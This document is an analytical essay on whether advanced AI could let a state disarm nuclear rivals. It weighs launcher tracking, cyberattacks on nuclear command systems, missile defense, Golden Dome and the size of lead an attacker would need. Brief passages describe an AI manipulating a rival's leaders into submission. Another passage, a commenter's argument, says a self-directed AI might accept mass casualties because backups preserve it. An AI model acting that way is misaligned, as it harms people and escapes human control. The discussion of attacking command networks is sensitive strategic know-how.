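Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has made the most detailed case that hiders will keep their advantage. His 2023 book responds to people who expect AI to make hiding impossible. One of them is Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator. According to *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book, she fears that sensors everywhere and big-data analysis will let states reliably detect mobile missiles and submarines. The review also cites Bracken's suggestion that AI will combine data from many kinds of sensors, a process called sensor fusion, to give a far better picture than any one kind could.

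Geist thinks AI may help deception more than detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this with the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues that superintelligence could enable a disarming strike. According to a review in Insight Turkey, Geist traces the hope of seeing everything to an American air-defense network of the 1950s, and argues that opponents have repeatedly defeated that hope by moving around and exploiting ambiguity. He calls AI systems that spread confusion "fog-of-war machines."

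His argument also has a stronger version, that some of the attacker's problems are too hard for any computer. Fearon describes this claim in two ways in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. In one note, he says Geist argues that results in theoretical computer science make it certain that AGI could not solve the sensor-fusion problems of a disarming strike. In another, he says only that the problem "may be" intractable, even for quantum computers.

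The mathematics in Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* supports a weaker claim than that every disarming strike would fail. The book's formal appendices contain the mathematics of tracking, a probabilistic treatment of camouflage and deception, and what he calls a "rudimentary model" of ontological confrontation (roughly, a contest over how the opponent makes sense of what it sees). A theorem about tracking applies to only part of the process of finding and destroying nuclear forces, and a rudimentary model is too limited to prove a claim about all strikes.

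A standard tracking problem illustrates how much a proof of this kind can establish. Suppose a satellite takes three pictures of 100 identical trucks, and an analyst wants to know which dots show the same truck. There are about 10³¹⁶ ways to match the dots across the pictures. A computer can quickly find the best match between two pictures. With three or more, the general problem is "NP-hard," which means that every known method for solving every case exactly takes enormously more time as the number of trucks rises. Most computer scientists doubt that any method can avoid this growth.

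But an attacker does not have to solve every case. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online post about AI in general, points out that complexity theory mostly describes how exact, fully general methods behave as problems grow without limit. Real trucks are often far apart, and a truck can't cross a mountain range between two pictures, so most of the 10³¹⁶ matches are implausible. Approximate methods could work well in practice, but they would still make some mistakes, and even 98 percent accuracy would not be enough to destroy all of 100 launchers.

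Geist's case is stronger where it depends on missing information. If a decoy and a real launcher look identical to every sensor the attacker has, a better computer cannot tell them apart. In the example with 900 decoys, each vehicle would still have a 10 percent chance of being real after any amount of analysis. Whether a state can build decoys that good depends on engineering, and could change each time the attacker adds a new sensor. Press thinks AI will get better at finding subtle differences as it trains on more data. He also notes that even skeptics accept that the people who run nuclear forces will become less confident their weapons can survive.

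### A strike nobody can rehearse

Fearon's main objection would apply even if AI could find every weapon. A disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can test the whole operation under real conditions. He does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

The survivor calculation shows how demanding such a test would be. To be 95 percent confident that its success rate against each launcher was at least 0.9989, an attacker would need about 2,800 realistic trials without a failure. The trials would have to include the victim's actual decoys and its behavior in a crisis, which the attacker has never seen. Simulations could replace some of the trials, but they would repeat any mistake in the attacker's assumptions.

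Parts of the chain are easier to test than Fearon suggests. A state can practice following another country's submarines for years without firing at them, as the United States did during the Cold War. It can also predict where a launcher will go next and check whether the launcher turns up there. Success would be good evidence that the state can track these forces in peacetime, but much weaker evidence that it could still track them after the victim orders every launcher to hide, jams the sensors and brings out decoys it had kept in storage.

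Lalwani asks how a president would react to an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with a stated certainty of 100 percent. A careful president would have doubts, but players in Schneider and colleagues' wargame trusted a cyber weapon they could not test, so uncertainty may restrain leaders less than it should.

### Surprise and the order of attack

An attacker's best chance would be a surprise strike in peacetime. Pimpale points out that most of the victim's weapons would then be in silos, ports, airfields and truck bases with known locations, and only a handful of submarines would be hidden. He considers this the most technically feasible form of disarming strike. Much of the debate over decoys and mobile launchers would not apply, because the launchers would still be parked.

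A state can make its nuclear forces harder to find by keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers on the road, though this costs money and raises the risk of accidents. Bracken's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a Foreign Policy Research Institute report, describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together. A state that noticed an attacker's new satellites and drones would probably change how it deploys its forces before the attacker had them all in place.

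The need for surprise also limits when someone carrying out a pivotal act could use this option. If the attacker disabled Chinese data centers first and waited to see how China reacted, China could disperse its launchers within hours and send more submarines to sea. To keep the element of surprise, the attacker would have to strike the nuclear forces before the data centers or at the same time.

Acting against every country's AI would also mean disarming more than one nuclear power, which is less likely to succeed than disarming one. If the United States had a 90 percent chance of fully disarming Russia and an independent 90 percent chance of fully disarming China, its chance of disarming both would be 81 percent. It would also have to strike both at once, since an attack on either one would put the other's forces on alert.

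## Blocking launch orders and intercepting missiles

An attacker that doubts it can destroy every nuclear weapon could try to cut the surviving weapons' crews off from the leaders who would order a launch, or shoot down the warheads in flight. Either would lower *c*, the victim's chance of being able to retaliate, and the attacker would not need to know where the surviving weapons were.

### How a launch order travels

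A state's nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) carries warnings to its leaders and their orders to its nuclear forces. Satellites and radars detect signs of an attack, and officers judge whether they are real. The leaders then confer, and if they decide to retaliate, command centers send a coded order to missile bases, submarines and bombers, where crews check that it is genuine before launching. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American network consists of more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, several kinds of radar, detectors for nuclear explosions, and fixed and mobile command centers.

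An attacker could bomb parts of this network, but some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground, which Lalwani says is deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI would help little against these bunkers, because the difficulty is destroying them, not finding them. It might help more against warning satellites and command posts on trucks or aircraft.

People in a bunker also need a way to get messages out, so states use several channels, such as cables, satellites, aircraft and radio on different frequencies. A launch order is short, so one slow channel may be enough. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of cutting each of five independent channels would cut all five only about 59 percent of the time. Channels that ran on the same software could fail together. Winter-Levy says states guard against this by using different software on different systems, and some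 parts may not be digital.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to undermine nuclear command, control and communications, and also the hardest to assess. The main barrier to hacking is "air-gapping", or keeping systems physically separate from outside networks. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, assumes that states already air-gap much of their nuclear systems and expects them to do so more rigorously if AI makes hacking easier. States cannot fully isolate submarines and mobile launchers, which need radio, but Fearon suspects that strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes could protect those links.

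Isolating a computer system from the internet does not fully protect it. Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges that had no direct internet connection, and an insider or a supplier can carry malicious code into an isolated system. Human procedures add another barrier, because a hacker who controlled a computer would still not control the officers who check an order and carry it out. These procedures protect a state better against false orders than against blocked ones, because officers can refuse a suspicious order but cannot carry out one they never receive.

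The attacker would also have to stay inside the network undetected for a long time. It could not test its malicious code on the real target, because the test might look like the start of a disarming first strike. It would have to build a copy of the network to practice on, and Winter-Levy notes that the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the world's most secret systems.

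The hacking abilities of leading AI systems in 2026 make such an attack more plausible, but they are weak evidence about nuclear networks. The American government websites that OpenAI agents probed that year, for example, were on the public internet. In many tests, a model can also retry after failing. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97 percent of the time. But an attacker that has to disable a nuclear network at a particular minute gets one attempt, and a failure could put the victim's forces on alert.

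Governments do not publish tests of their NC3, so outsiders cannot tell how well it would withstand an attack. They can learn more from public results about the ordinary software, suppliers and power systems around it. Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix weaknesses, and Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

Governments may be adding new weaknesses to their own nuclear command systems. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to these systems to process information faster. This gives an attacker more software and data to corrupt. Kimball also warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment. He proposes that the three governments discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading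 to nuclear escalation.

### What a short blackout is worth

Fearon expects the victim to restore its communications eventually, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an attack on command centers would realistically delay decisions by minutes or hours. Even a half-hour delay could matter, because it would keep the victim from launching its silo missiles on warning, and the attacker's missiles could arrive in that time. A few more hours would let the attacker destroy some of the other forces one after another instead of all at once. Submarines at sea could wait until communications were restored.

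A communications blackout would be much less useful to an attacker that wanted to disable only data centers, because the victim's leaders would still have all their weapons and more reason to use them once technicians restored communications.

### When silence leads to a launch

Nuclear-armed states have long worried that an enemy might kill or isolate their leaders, and several have made arrangements to retaliate anyway.

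One arrangement is to delegate launch authority in advance. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if there was no time to reach him. Delegation makes it pointless to isolate the president, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war, and they may know less about what is happening.

Each British ballistic-missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the United Kingdom, he opens the letter, which may contain an order to retaliate. The crew must therefore be able to launch without a message from London, so an attacker could not rely on jamming London's transmissions to prevent retaliation.

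The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which Winter-Levy describes as designed to retaliate automatically if the country's leadership was destroyed. Former Soviet officers have described a less automatic version, in which sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions and a small crew in a bunker makes the final decision if it has lost contact with the military's high command. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still in service.

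A cyberattack alone might not trigger the British or Russian arrangements, because both also depend on evidence of a nuclear attack. They are a bigger problem for an attacker that disrupts communications while striking silos with nuclear weapons, because the strikes would provide that evidence. North Korea's law sets a lower threshold, calling for an immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command.

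Launch on warning is the arrangement most likely to turn a limited attack into a nuclear war, because it requires leaders to act on incomplete information. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen. An officer whose screens went blank while the country's data centers were failing would have less reason to stay calm.

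An attack on NC3 can therefore lower *c* and still make retaliation more likely. If it cut *c* from 90 percent to 30 percent but raised *w*, the chance that someone with authority decides to retaliate, from 10 percent to 50 percent, the overall risk would rise from 9 percent to 15 percent. Fear of such an attack could have a similar effect years earlier. In Schneider and colleagues' wargame, some vulnerable teams planned to let lower-level commanders launch.

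### Three chances to intercept a missile

A state that failed to prevent a launch could still try to shoot down the missiles. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides the flight of an intercontinental missile into three phases, and the defender faces different difficulties in each. The times in the table are for a North Korean missile aimed at the United States.

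| Phase | Duration | What helps the defender | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost: the engines are burning | Three to five minutes | The missile is large and bright, and has not yet released its warheads | Interceptors have to be very close |
| Midcourse: the warhead coasts through space | 20 to 30 minutes | There is more time | Decoys and debris travel with the warhead |
| Terminal: the warhead re-enters the atmosphere | Less than a minute | Air strips away light decoys | Each defensive site protects only a small area |

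To hit a missile in its boost phase, an interceptor fired from land, sea or air typically has to start within about 500 kilometers of the interception point, and the defender has less than a minute to fire it after detecting the launch. Ships and aircraft outside Russia or China could not get that close to missiles launched from deep inland. Interceptors in orbit could pass overhead, but at any given moment most of them would be elsewhere. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel North Korean missile, would take more than 1,600 orbital interceptors.

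The midcourse phase gives the defender more time, but a cheap, light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. The attacker can also blind radars and infrared sensors with a nuclear explosion high above the Earth. By the time the atmosphere has separated the decoys from the warhead, the warhead is about ten seconds from exploding.

AI might help defenders predict a missile's path and tell warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy notes that AI would need reliable data on the decoys, which other states have strong reason to hide. They could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data. Fearon adds that some weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, can change course unpredictably, so even the best software might not predict their paths.

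### How well current defenses work

The American Physical Society studied whether American defenses could stop one North Korean missile or a salvo of ten. It judged that current defenses have little capability against them and expected this to remain true for 15 years. It left out Russian and Chinese forces, which it considers much harder to stop. The United States has spent about $400 billion on defense against ballistic missiles since 1957.

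Israel's success against Iran's attack in April 2024 can make missile defense look more effective than it would be in a nuclear war. Many of the weapons Iran fired were slow drones, and about half of its ballistic missiles reportedly failed on their own. The American Physical Society suggests that the defenders intercepted 60 to 80 percent of the ballistic missiles that did not fail. Those were medium-range missiles, less than half as fast as intercontinental ones, and Iran had given advance warning. An 80 percent interception rate protected Israel well against conventional warheads but would be disastrous against nuclear ones.

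Tests of the main American missile defense system have also been easier than a real attack would be. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* describes them as few and scripted, without sophisticated decoys, multiple warheads or attacks on the system's sensors.

### Twenty surviving warheads

Suppose a disarming first strike leaves the victim with 20 warheads, and the victim launches all of them. If the attacker's defenses have a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead, two get through on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none gets through is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

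| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The attacker would need to stop each missile about 99.5 percent of the time to have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 20. The American Physical Society estimates that one nuclear explosion over a major American city could kill a million people.

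Decoys make these odds worse. If each of the 20 warheads travels with ten decoys that the defender cannot recognize, there are 220 objects to shoot at. The United States has 44 interceptors in its main system, so it could fire one at a fifth of them. About four of those targets would be warheads. At 90 percent success, the interceptors would destroy three or four, and about 16 warheads would get through. The victim could add decoys more cheaply than the attacker could add interceptors.

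Even so, defenses that would fail against a full arsenal could help after a first strike. If an attacker had an independent 98 percent chance of destroying each of 100 single-warhead launchers, it would have about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. Adding a defense with a 90 percent chance of stopping each remaining warhead would raise the chance of escaping retaliation to about 82 percent. This is why *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats missile defense as a way to stop warheads that survive a first strike.

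The benefit of missile defense nearly disappears if the launchers survive because of a single mistake by the attacker. In the earlier example, where a disguise might save 20 of the 100 launchers, the same defense would raise the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation only from about 89 percent to about 91 percent. Missile defense works well against a few stray warheads, but an attacker that has misunderstood how its opponent hides launchers will face too many at once.

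### Golden Dome

The United States is trying to build a much larger defense, called Golden Dome. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for protection against all kinds of missile attack, including attacks by major powers. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the program's head, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, described a narrower first goal in September 2026. The Pentagon plans to connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on American leaders. A later stage, due by 2035, would add technologies such as directed-energy weapons. The first stage would also matter for NC3, because it is meant to make it harder to cut American forces off from their commanders.

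Guetlein expects the program to cost $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with space-based interceptors making up about 70 percent of the cost of buying it. Guetlein says that outside estimates misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems, so they do not directly contradict each other.

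The budget office's version of the whole system could handle an attack by North Korea or a small one by Russia or China, but a full-scale attack by a major power would still overwhelm it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the system's 7,800 interceptors in orbit could engage only ten targets at once.

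Some experts want a smaller missile defense system that could stop what strategists call "ragged retaliation", the weakened and disorganized response of a state that has just suffered a first strike. War on the Rocks doubts that even this is achievable. A single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, and a defense that intercepted 90 percent of the warheads would let about ten through.

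The schedule is also uncertain. In August 2026, Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first ground tests for space-based interceptors and that flight tests would begin in 2027. By the end of November, officials had dropped several of them from parts of the competition for performing poorly at that first milestone, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. Officials cut SpaceX from the software competition but kept it in the hardware one.

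Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion for Golden Dome by April (El Cronista, *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*). Further money is in doubt, because a Republican-led committee sharply cut the administration's latest request in November (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that week that work was continuing with the previous year's money (Minadeo, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

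Rivals can respond to Golden Dome before they know whether it works. The American Physical Society observes that a missile defense gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race immediately. A state that hoped to use such a defense in a pivotal act would spend years building it in public while its opponents added warheads, decoys and other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon.

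### Torpedoes and smuggled weapons

Russia is already developing weapons that avoid missile defenses. One is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself and can supposedly travel thousands of miles to a coastal target. A space-based defense designed to intercept ballistic missiles would not stop it. Fearon mentions suggestions that Russia might place such weapons on the seabed in advance. Russia is also working on Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

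A state could also smuggle small nuclear weapons into an opponent's country and leave them there. Fearon asks why a government could not do this, given that criminals smuggle in huge volumes of drugs despite great efforts to stop them. Ukraine showed in 2025 that a state can sneak conventional weapons deep into a nuclear power's territory.

The comparison with drug smuggling makes nuclear smuggling look easier than it would be. A drug smuggler can lose many shipments and still make a profit, but the discovery of one nuclear weapon would expose the plan and could start a war. The smuggling state would also have to trust its agents with the weapon, keep it working, and retain some way to order its use. To deter an opponent, the state would have to hint that the weapon existed, which would prompt the opponent to start searching.

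An actor with very advanced AI might be good at that search. It could compare shipping records, travel, communications and camera footage across the whole country, and it would be searching its own territory, where nobody could jam its sensors or shoot down its drones. Fearon considers this objection but does not see how anything short of nearly universal mind control could guarantee success, or even allow a meaningful estimate of the odds.

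He is probably right that no search could offer a guarantee. If AI surveillance had an independent 95 percent chance of finding each of ten hidden weapons, it would still have about a 40 percent chance of missing at least one. In practice the chances would not be independent, since finding one weapon would help investigators look for the rest. Strong but imperfect surveillance could still make smuggling too risky for many states to attempt, especially after a war had begun and the borders had closed.

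The attacker would also have to keep searching long after its first strike. Leaders who had lost their missiles but hidden a few warheads could wait months for a chance to deliver one, and the attacker would not know whether any were left.

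## How large a lead would be needed

The capability margin is how far an attacker's AI and the industry behind it exceed what its opponents can field. It is a more useful condition for a pivotal act than being ahead in AI, which is too vague. The margin an attacker needs depends on what it is trying to do. An attacker with an AI good enough to ruin every foreign training run could still lose a city to a warhead hidden in a shipping container.

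### Three margins

- **Disabling margin:** the lead an attacker needs to stop every rival AI project and keep it stopped.
- **Restraint margin:** the lead it needs to do this without provoking nuclear retaliation.
- **Disarming margin:** the lead it needs to neutralize the nuclear arsenals too, so that nobody can retaliate.

Disabling a rival's AI program requires the smallest lead. An attacker may not need any lead to cause a short delay, since MAIM relies on lagging states being able to sabotage the leader. Stopping rivals permanently takes a large and lasting lead, because they will rebuild, hide chips and fix whatever weakness the attacker used. But the attacker can make some mistakes, because if it misses a tenth of a rival's chips, it can look for them the next month.

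The restraint margin is harder to estimate, because a more capable attacker is also more frightening. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how AI might help through "escalation management." The leading state would take what it wanted in small steps, each too minor to be worth a nuclear war, while its AI persuaded the rival's elite that resistance was hopeless. The essay also explains why this might fail. Nobody can predict which demand leaders will refuse, since that may depend on domestic politics or personal honor, so the AI would have to simulate or manipulate their decisions. Those leaders could have their own AI advisers to help them resist manipulation. Gradual steps are also poorly suited to a pivotal act, which takes away a state's whole AI program at once.

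A state would need a far larger lead to destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal than to disable its AI program. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city and cannot be moved, whereas a warhead fits in a truck. Losing nine-tenths of its chips would cripple a state's AI program, but China would still have 62 warheads after losing the same share of its arsenal. The attacker also gets only one attempt at disarming a rival, because any surviving nuclear forces will be on alert afterward. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, while two have most of the AI projects worth attacking.

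According to Pimpale, a state could disarm a major rival only if it could prevent a launch on warning, find or suppress most of the forces designed to survive a first strike, and intercept whatever was left.

### Eight arsenals at once

A nuclear-armed attacker faces eight other nuclear-armed states. If it has a 95 percent chance of neutralizing each state's arsenal and the outcomes are independent, its chance of neutralizing all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. That leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one state could retaliate.

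| Chance of success against each arsenal | Two arsenals | Five arsenals | Eight arsenals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 66% |
| 98% | 96% | 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 92% |

The attacker would need about a 98.7 percent chance of success against each of the eight other nuclear-armed states to have a 90 percent chance of succeeding against all of them. A laboratory that acted without its own government's approval might have to worry about all nine nuclear-armed states.

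The outcomes would probably be correlated, as with individual launchers. If the chance of success against each arsenal were 95 percent, the chance of complete success could be as low as 60 percent, if no two failures coincided, or as high as 95 percent, if they always did. It cannot exceed the chance against the hardest target, so if the United States had only a 70 percent chance of disarming Russia, its overall chance would be at most 70 percent.

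Of the eight, the United Kingdom, France and Israel would be very unlikely to fire nuclear weapons at the United States over lost data centers, which leaves an American attacker with five arsenals to consider. Pimpale points out that if China were the attacker, it might have to deal with British and French weapons as well as American ones, because NATO's mutual defense commitment covers an attack on the United States. He considers it extremely unclear whether Britain and France would follow through.

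An attacker could also try to disarm only its main rivals and hope that the others stayed out. Suppose the United States had a 95 percent chance of disarming Russia and the same chance of disarming China, while each of the other six states had a 2 percent chance of retaliating. The United States would then have about an 80 percent chance of escaping retaliation, which is better than if it tried to disarm everyone. But governments that had just seen Russia and China disarmed might think they were next. If that raised the chance of retaliation to 9 percent for each of the six, the United States' chance of escaping it would fall to about 51 percent.

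### How many surviving warheads would deter

How close to perfect an attack must be depends on how much damage the attacker would accept. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, set a high standard for deterring the Soviet Union. He wanted American forces to be able to absorb a first strike and then kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. His analysts calculated that about 200 one-megaton warheads could kill a fifth of the population, and that each warhead beyond about 400 would add much less damage.

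McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought such calculations had little to do with how leaders behave. In a 1969 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that any real political leader would see a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb on one of his own cities as a catastrophic blunder, and that ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond anything in history.

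For each standard, the table shows what share of an arsenal an attacker would have to destroy, block or intercept to keep the average number of warheads that get through down to the given level. It uses the stockpiles of 620 warheads for China and 4,400 for Russia.

| Warheads that get through | Share of China's arsenal to neutralize | Share of Russia's arsenal to neutralize |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (roughly McNamara's standard) | 68% | 95.5% |
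| 10 | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 99.95% |
| 1 (still too many for Bundy) | 99.84% | 99.98% |

The figures are rough, because most modern warheads are less powerful than one megaton and many of Russia's are short-range weapons that could not reach the United States. But the choice of standard clearly matters. An attacker that could tolerate McNamara's level of damage could leave almost a third of China's warheads untouched, while one that shared Bundy's view would have to neutralize nearly all of them.

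Bundy is the better guide to how most governments would act. McNamara was deciding how many weapons to buy, and a planner who wants to be certain of deterring an enemy will assume that it takes a lot of destruction. Bundy had watched leaders decide whether to risk nuclear retaliation. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States had many times more warheads than the Soviet Union, yet Kennedy and his advisers did not want to risk losing even a few cities.

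Some attackers would accept more damage and so would need a smaller lead. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments and states already at war may be more willing to lose a city or two. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that an AI acting for itself might accept even the destruction of 99 percent of its own side, because it could restore lost copies of itself from backups. The essay's author replies that governments might also take greater risks once machines ran the economy and leaders had secured their own safety, because leaders would then have less practical need to protect civilians.

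### What a lead of a few months is worth

People usually describe an AI lead in months or years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He thought such a lead would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it.

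The value of a lead depends on how fast the technology is improving. If AI doubles the speed of a country's research every four months, a state that is a year ahead does research eight times as fast as its rival. If the doubling takes two years, the same lead makes its research about 1.4 times as fast. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at seven months, which would make American research about 3.4 times as fast as China's with a four-month doubling time and 1.2 times as fast with a two-year one.

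He is unsure which country will be ahead by the 2030s, since a slower race would favor China's stronger industry, but he expects one of them to pull away. Laboratories stay close today partly because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, and governments may stop this. Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at close to the same time. They add that even a temporary leader would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last.

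Pimpale's scenario is set in 2032 to 2038 and does not require superintelligence. In it, AI does almost all routine office work and most programming, and makes military engineering much faster and cheaper for the leading country. He estimates that, once its AI lead was large enough, this country would need two to five years to build what a disarming first strike requires. The low end looks too optimistic even by his own figures, because he estimates three to five years for missile defense alone and says the whole scheme depends on it.

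The lead also has to last until the attacker has built its weapons. If China reached the same level of AI seven months after the United States, a three-year American construction program would be about a fifth of the way through. China could spend the remaining 29 months designing countermeasures with an AI as good as the one that designed the American weapons, unless the United States had pulled further ahead in the meantime.

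### What greater intelligence can supply

An AI can supply designs, analysis and plans. It might invent a cheaper interceptor, find a submarine's faint trace in old sensor data, or work out the timing of thousands of strikes. The attacker would still have to build the interceptors, put the sensors in the ocean and move the missiles into range.

The time needed for building and testing limits how much even a very fast AI can shorten a weapons program. Suppose a program takes ten years, with six spent on design and analysis and four on building and testing. An AI that does the design and analysis ten times faster cuts the program to 4.6 years, and an infinitely fast AI cuts it only to four. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which Pimpale cites when he warns that AI will stop speeding up research once the bottleneck is how fast people can run experiments.

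His missile defense plan would put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, each weighing about a metric ton. A rocket that could lift 100 tons would have to fly 1,000 times, which would take almost three years at one flight a day. He estimates the total cost at about $20 billion, a small sum for a superpower. That estimate assumes launches at $100 per kilogram, a sixteenth of the current price he gives, and interceptors at roughly a tenth of what a similar American design from the 1980s would cost in today's money. At the current launch price, getting the interceptors into orbit would cost $160 billion, not counting the interceptors themselves.

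Organizations can also be slow to use a good design. Fearon notes that a good idea for a drone swarm becomes a weapon only after people build factories and make thousands of small decisions about production and training, and these people often want different things. An analysis from the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread. A country's ability to adopt them widely often matters more than its ability to invent them.

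AI could also shorten these delays. Pimpale expects AI agents to coordinate large projects better than people, because agents can share what they know directly. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States and China cover their interiors with factories that build more factories. If those factories doubled their output every six months, a state would have 16 times its original capacity after two years. But it would have to build the first ones with the industry it already had, and its rivals could see them from space.

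More intelligence also cannot replace information the attacker cannot get. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that even an arbitrarily intelligent AI could not predict some important events, because no measurement is perfect and tiny errors grow in chaotic systems. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. An attacker that needed clear skies over a missile base could not choose the date of the attack half a year ahead.

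Edward Geist and his RAND colleague Alvin Moon try to identify such limits more broadly in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025). As Fearon notes, they discuss constraints from the laws of physics and computational complexity. Limits of this kind rule out perfect prediction, but an attacker may not need it. An attacker whose satellite watches a truck all day does not have to predict where the truck will go, and silos do not move.

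### The build-up and the countermeasures

Rivals would respond while the attacker was building. Suppose a rival has *D* launchers and the attacker can currently neutralize *A* of them. Each year, the rival adds *d* launchers and the attacker adds enough capacity to neutralize *a* more. The attacker catches up after (*D* − *A*) / (*a* − *d*) years, or never if *d* is at least as large as *a*.

An attacker that can destroy all but 100 of the defender's launchers, and adds the capacity to destroy 50 more each year, will be ready in two years if the defender does nothing. It will need five years if the defender adds 30 launchers a year, and 20 years if the defender adds 45. Decoys and hidden weapons also delay the attacker, because they reduce the number of real launchers that a given force can destroy.

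If the two sides have equal budgets, the race depends on whether adding a launcher costs more than neutralizing one. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. At those prices, missile defense is a losing strategy. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the attacker could afford to stop every missile its rival added. The figures are only illustrative, but that would be a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The attacker would then need a larger budget to win, unless one interceptor could reliably stop more than one missile.

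Pimpale gives two reasons, besides the price of a single weapon, for thinking that the lagging state cannot keep up. He argues that past arms races ended when they became too expensive for both sides, but that in this one the leader's costs would keep falling. The leader could also redesign its weapons faster than the other side could find ways around them. He therefore expects a larger arsenal to work well early in the race but badly later.

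Fearon thinks the lagging state has many cheap ways to respond, even without advanced AI. It could use decoys, hide warheads or put weapons in remote orbits. He also cites his colleague Andrew Lim's suggestion that states worried about their missile submarines being detected at sea could keep them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and China's Lake Qinghai, where enemy vessels could not hunt them. The idea would suit Russia better than China, because Baikal is more than 1,600 meters deep and Qinghai only about 30.

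The Modern War Institute adds that AI could help the hiding side with underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine, or with fake images inserted into an enemy's satellite feeds. Both armies in Ukraine already use decoys that copy the appearance, radar signature and heat of real equipment. According to the analysis, any decisive lead in this contest would probably be brief and hard to recognize at the time.

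Fearon has the stronger argument when the defender has good AI or enough warning. Pimpale concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, and that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually much easier than defending against retaliation. China has also shown that a state can expand its arsenal quickly without a large advantage in AI. The Stockholm institute's estimate of China's stockpile rose from 350 warheads at the start of 2021 to 620 at the start of 2026, or about 54 more each year.

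Pimpale's argument is more convincing when applied to a state with little AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI to improve its forces. Uncertainty about whether a strike would work would give China time to make the success of a strike even less certain. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it would gain less from a delay. The essay predicts that Russia's economy and armed forces will become obsolete, and suggests that the country might collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did, without being attacked.

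A state losing the race could still make a desperate threat, such as preparing to set off bombs on its own territory that were designed to spread as much fallout as possible. Pimpale thinks this could deter even a state with a large AI lead. However, most of the fallout would land on the country that used the bombs, and every government downwind would oppose them.

### The incentive to strike during a build-up

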